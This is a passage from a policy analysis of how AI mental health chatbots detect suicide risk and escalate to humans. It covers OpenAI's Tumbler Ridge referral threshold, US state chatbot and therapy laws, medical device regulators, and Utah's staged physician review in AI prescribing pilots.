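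Wilcox would rather offer the feature to every user before an emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found it fairly simple to set up, but thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset. In her organisation's focus groups, people who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, pointed out that seriously suicidal people often believe they are a burden, so they may be the least willing to nominate anyone.

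### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for telling the police

In June 2025, after a person had reviewed an alert, OpenAI banned a user's ChatGPT account without telling the police. In February 2026, the user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and injured about 25 before dying, according to police allegations reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

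O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers had considered banning it and referring it to the police. They banned it but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. O'Leary added that OpenAI had since loosened its referral criteria, because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account.

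Survivors describe the decision differently. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that teachers, students and a principal filed complaints in September, alleging that the safety team recommended telling the police and that company leaders overruled it to protect OpenAI's reputation. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, denied that the executive named in the suits was involved in the decision, and said it was untrue that the people who make such decisions do not prioritise safety. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has apologised to the town for the company not reporting the account.

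If O'Leary's account is right, part of the problem was the word "imminent". The attack was eight months away, so a reviewer could have applied the rule correctly and still made no referral. Suicide screening has a middle level for such cases, a further assessment without an emergency response. O'Leary's letter mentions nothing between a ban and a call to the police. By April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described a further step, in which reviewers can send potentially serious cases for deeper investigation using structured criteria before anyone decides whether to notify the police.

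A lower threshold would send the police to many more people who were never going to hurt anyone. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 worrying accounts a year and ten belong to future attackers. A rule that refers nine of those ten and 5% of the rest would lead to about 500 needless referrals, or 55 for each correct one. Many people would accept that to prevent a mass shooting, though they might accept it less readily if they pictured the police arriving at the home of a distressed teenager who had been writing fiction. Referrals also prevent attacks only if the police can act on the information. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that British Columbia, which is also suing, asserts that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack, but nobody can verify that from the outcome alone.

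The ban did not stop the user from returning. O'Leary acknowledges that the suspect had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the suspect's name became public. A mental health service that locks out a user in crisis runs a similar risk, because the person may continue with another chatbot, where the service's staff cannot see the conversations.

Outsiders still can't check the reviewers' judgement. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the province's attorney general as saying that the company has refused to share the suspect's chat history with the province. Without it, the province can't tell whether the reviewers misread a clear threat or correctly applied a threshold that was too high.

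## What laws and professional bodies require

In the United States, most binding rules on how a chatbot must respond to talk of suicide come from the states. Companion chatbot laws, the best known of which is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), require operators to detect such talk and refer the user to a crisis service. Twelve states had enacted such laws by June 2026, all requiring a protocol for referring suicidal users to help, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

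Therapy laws restrict what AI may do in mental health care. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* and the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) reserve therapy for human professionals. The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 452* (2025) allows mental health chatbots under certain conditions.

| Law | Whom it covers | What must be detected | What must follow | Must a person act on an alert? |
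|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Expressions of suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | Referral to a crisis service | No |
| New York, in force since November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | Suicidal ideation or self-harm | Referral to a crisis service | No |
| Oregon, SB 1546, from January 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots | Suicidal ideation or self-harm, including intent | Immediate connection to resources such as 988 | No |
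| Washington, HB 2225, from January 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots | Suicidal ideation or self-harm, including self-harm related to eating disorders | Referral to a crisis service | No |
| Rhode Island, enacted June 2026 | Operators of chatbots | Suicidal ideation, self-harm or harm to others | Referral as soon as the user expresses the risk | No |
| Illinois | Anyone offering therapy, and licensed professionals other than physicians | Nothing | Nothing | No, but a licensed professional must conduct the therapy |
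| Nevada, AB 406 | AI providers, mental health professionals and public schools | Nothing | Nothing | No, but AI may not provide the care |
| Utah, HB 452 | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Risk of harm, if the supplier wants a legal defence | A protocol for responding to acute danger in real time | No |

### Referral without review

California's definition of a companion chatbot covers AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and some voice assistants, but not mental health apps. Whether it covers an app such as Ash will probably depend on how courts read "social needs".

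An operator can comply with the California act using a single alert level. When a user expresses suicidal ideation, the software shows a crisis line, and nobody has to read the conversation. In the invented example from the start, the plan the user states on Saturday night clearly requires a referral. Her remark on Thursday that her family would manage better without her may not require one, because the act doesn't define suicidal ideation and the operator has to decide whether feeling like a burden counts.

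The 2026 laws mostly widen the list of dangers covered. Connecticut, like Rhode Island, adds harm to others. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the protocols typically involve a hotline referral or escalation to human moderators, so an operator can usually choose the referral. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026) describes Oregon's law as connecting teenagers in crisis to human care. That care comes from services such as the 988 line, and a person becomes involved only if the teenager contacts one of them.

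California also requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define the phrase. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson says she knows of no scalable, validated method for predicting who intends to harm themselves outside clinical settings. The act requires less than that. An operator only has to recognise what a user expresses, and monitors do this well when the words are explicit. Hanson's concern is better founded for passive ideation. In one test she describes, a user mentioned wondering about death, and the chatbot treated the remark as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. Connecticut's law instead refers to "clinical best practices and expertise", which is no easier to apply.

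An injured user in California can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An operator can therefore lose money by missing a referral but breaks no rule by making a needless one. Because the law adds almost no penalty for false alarms to the earlier cost formula, it favors lower alert thresholds. Lower thresholds do little harm if an alert only displays a banner, but they could overload reviewers if the same threshold also sends them conversations.

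From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they issued, and the state will publish the data. These counts will be a poor measure of safety because they don't show how many people at risk a monitor missed. In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations a day, a monitor with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would issue 194 referrals, 95 of them to people at risk. A worse monitor could issue 50 correct referrals and 144 needless ones. Both operators would report the same total, although the first monitor missed five people and the second missed 50. Operators could detect the difference by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations, but the act doesn't require them to.

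Detection can also conflict with privacy law. Hanson points out that Washington's My Health My Data Act restricts the use of health information that a company infers about someone, and a monitor's conclusion that a user is suicidal is an inference of this kind. The conflict is probably worst for monitors that track a user over weeks.

### When the law forbids the monitor

The Illinois act bars licensed professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", and it has no exception for emergencies. Read literally, this could stop an Illinois therapist from using a monitor that alerts her when a client seems suicidal. A narrower reading might allow software that finds the words "I want to die", since it may be detecting a statement without inferring a mental state. Detecting hopelessness that builds over several sessions would be harder to defend. The act does permit the analysis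 of trends, but only with anonymised data, which wouldn't show the therapist which client to contact.

In Nevada, mental health professionals can use AI only for administrative tasks such as scheduling, billing and organising notes. Public schools cannot use it to perform the mental health duties of counsellors, psychologists or social workers. An AI monitor that ranks pupils by suicide risk and alerts the counsellor might well break that rule.

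Both acts exempt self-help products that don't claim to provide therapy. A company that describes its chatbot as a wellbeing tool may therefore avoid the restrictions, and neither act would then require the company to detect when a user is suicidal.

Five more states restricted AI therapy chatbots in 2026 (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Colorado's law, in force since August, prohibits AI from independently providing therapy. Another state's law lets professionals use AI tools if they first review and approve any mental health services, according to Digital Health Insights. This is the strictest form of human review, and an AI coach that answers clients at midnight could hardly comply. Rhode Island has a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

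Utah gives suppliers an incentive to follow a written policy, because doing so provides a defence if they are accused of breaking the state's licensing law. They must file the policy with the state, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Utah Law Aims to Regulate AI Mental Health Chatbots*. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*, the policy must describe how licensed professionals took part in development and how the supplier regularly tests the chatbot. It must also provide for a real-time response to acute risk of physical harm, and for tests to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. That last condition is the closest any of these laws comes to a performance standard. Applying it to missed crises would require knowing how often human therapists miss them.

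Utah has gone further in an agreement with one company, ElizaChat, whose app is for teenage students. ElizaChat must have a protocol for escalating severe cases to trusted adults, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*.

### Medical device regulators

In November 2025, an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) met to discuss mental health devices based on generative AI, including what evidence they need before release and what monitoring they need afterwards. The committee only gives advice, so the meeting created no requirements.

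The FDA's authority depends largely on what a company claims its product does. *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools*, a clinical guide, explains that software may qualify as a medical device if its maker claims it can diagnose, treat or mitigate a condition, while many consumer chatbots fall outside FDA oversight. It recommends ongoing audits for accuracy, equal performance across groups, and drift, a gradual change in how a model behaves. It also warns that surveillance after release is limited even for cleared products. Clearance is therefore weak evidence that a crisis monitor still works after the company updates its model.

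The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency also starts from a product's intended purpose. Since June 2025, makers of medical devices sold in Great Britain have had to collect safety data on products in use and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. A monitor's failure to detect a crisis could be such an incident if it contributed to a death, but the maker could report the failure only if it learned of it.

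### What professional bodies ask for

Professional bodies ask for more human involvement than the companion laws require, but in general terms. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Grando and Solomonides, 2026), a brief for a policy summit of the American Medical Informatics Association, calls for clear escalation pathways, clinical validation and monitoring after release. It outlines a graded scheme for patients who have left hospital after psychosis, with responses ranging from automated check-ins to outreach by health workers or emergency clinicians.

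Grando and Solomonides give the cautionary example of Nico, an invented patient who uses a chatbot after a month in hospital. He expresses hopelessness over several weeks, and the chatbot replies with generic motivational prompts. No alert goes out, and his care team cannot see what he wrote. A rule that triggers an alert when hopeless messages persist might have caught this, but Grando and Solomonides don't suggest how many messages it should take or how soon someone should respond.

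In its policy on AI in medicine, the American Medical Association calls for specified points at which a person intervenes in clinical decisions. Physicians should apply their judgement earlier when the potential for harm is greater. For a chatbot service, this supports sending the most dangerous conversations to a clinician first. In a November 2025 health advisory for the public and developers, the American Psychological Association warns against using chatbots and wellness apps as a substitute for care from a qualified professional.

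Sona's protocol cites a suicide-risk goal of the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals and other health organisations. Under the goal, these organisations should use a validated tool to screen patients whose main reason for care is a behavioural health condition. Staff should then assess anyone who screens positive, and document the level of risk and a plan to reduce it. Sona's clinicians follow a similar sequence by phone. But the goal binds accredited organisations, not apps in general, and it relies on staff already being in contact with the patient, whereas Sona's clinicians often couldn't reach the user.

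### Loosening review in stages: Utah's acne pilot

Utah's agreements with companies that use AI to prescribe medicines are far more specific about human review. The newest covers acne treatment rather than mental health. Since October 2026, Nolla Health has been running a one-year pilot in which AI chooses adults' first prescriptions of creams and gels.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. In the next stage, which runs up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

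The state's own account differs in places. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. The company can apply to move on only if the AI and the physicians agree in at least 95% of cases and the AI misses no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a case that the AI must refuse or hand to a person, such as a pregnant patient or severe acne. Physicians then review prescriptions weekly, and eventually audit at least 10% of them monthly. The requirement of "hundreds of cases" seems inconsistent with a first stage of 100 patients, unless many of them need several prescriptions.

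A severe adverse event must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription.

In a pilot with Legion Health, an AI renews existing prescriptions for drugs such as antidepressants. It must hand the patient to a human clinician immediately if it detects suicidality. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a physician to check the first 250 requests before the prescriptions are renewed, and to agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. Physicians then review the next 1,000 after renewal, and must agree on more than 99% before the pilot moves to monthly reviews of random samples.

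In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend an earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews common prescriptions. The board complained that it had heard of the agreement only after the system went live. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement is a controlled test. The state now presents proposals to a working group of the board before approving them. After about three months, physicians were still authorising every Doctronic request, according to the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but also had no robust evidence of benefit.

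### What evidence should permit each step down

An agreement rate is a poor test for a crisis monitor. If 1% of conversations are dangerous, a monitor that never raises an alert agrees with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time. It would pass Nolla's 95% test and Legion's 98% test while missing everyone in danger.

The rule about hard stops is better because it counts the cases that matter, but it needs enough of them. If five of Nolla's first 100 patients should be stopped and the AI stops all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%, by the same 95% bound as before. Showing that a crisis monitor misses fewer than 5% of dangerous conversations would take about 60 of them, as calculated earlier, with none missed. If 1% of conversations are dangerous, reviewers would have to read about 6,000 to find that many. If the monitor missed one, they would have to read about 9,400 to show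 the same miss rate.

Moving human review from before an action to after it also requires evidence that people can still correct a mistake when they find it. A physician can usually tell a patient to stop using an unsuitable acne cream the next day, but it may be too late to help if a clinician takes a day to read a suicide plan. A chatbot service could reasonably delay its review of vague distress, but it should still respond immediately to stated suicidal intent, however accurate the monitor has been.

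When review moves from every case to a sample, nobody looks at most individual errors. With a 10% sample, the AI would have to make about 22 errors before reviewers had a 90% chance of seeing one. Utah partly compensates by requiring a review of every reported adverse event. This works less well in mental health, where a user who comes to harm may never report it.

The evidence should also be separate for each kind of danger, because a monitor that detects suicidal ideation well might still be poor at detecting psychotic symptoms or violence by a partner. Utah made a similar change to Doctronic's agreement, which used to require 250 prescriptions in total and now requires 250 for each group of medications before that group can advance. A chatbot service could apply the same rule to each kind of danger.

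The comparison with clinicians must also be fair. Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may agree with it too readily, as physicians did in the simulated inbox study, so they should record their own decision before seeing it. A fixed agreement rate also makes little sense where clinicians disagree with each other, as psychiatrists did when rating AI replies about suicide. Slides from the State of Utah use a more sensible measure for Doctronic, reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

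### Sensitivity, response times and staffing

None of the laws, agreements or guidance described here sets a minimum sensitivity for a crisis monitor. Hanson notes that the companion laws also set no threshold for ending a conversation. A company could therefore run a monitor that misses half of all disclosures without breaching any numerical requirement, as long as it had a protocol and could defend its methods as evidence-based.

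The existing time limits apply to software or to reports to regulators. Rhode Island requires operators to refer users as soon as they express a risk, which an automated banner can do. Utah's 24-hour deadline and Britain's 15-day deadline are for telling a regulator about harm that has already happened. Legion's AI must refer a suicidal patient to a clinician immediately, but the state's summary gives no deadline for the clinician to respond.

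No rule fixes the number of reviewers either. The nearest equivalent is Utah's requirement that patients in its active pilots, including those with acne, can request a free consultation with a physician at any hour. The California act requires a companion chatbot to give a suicidal user a referral, but doesn't require the company to have anyone on duty.
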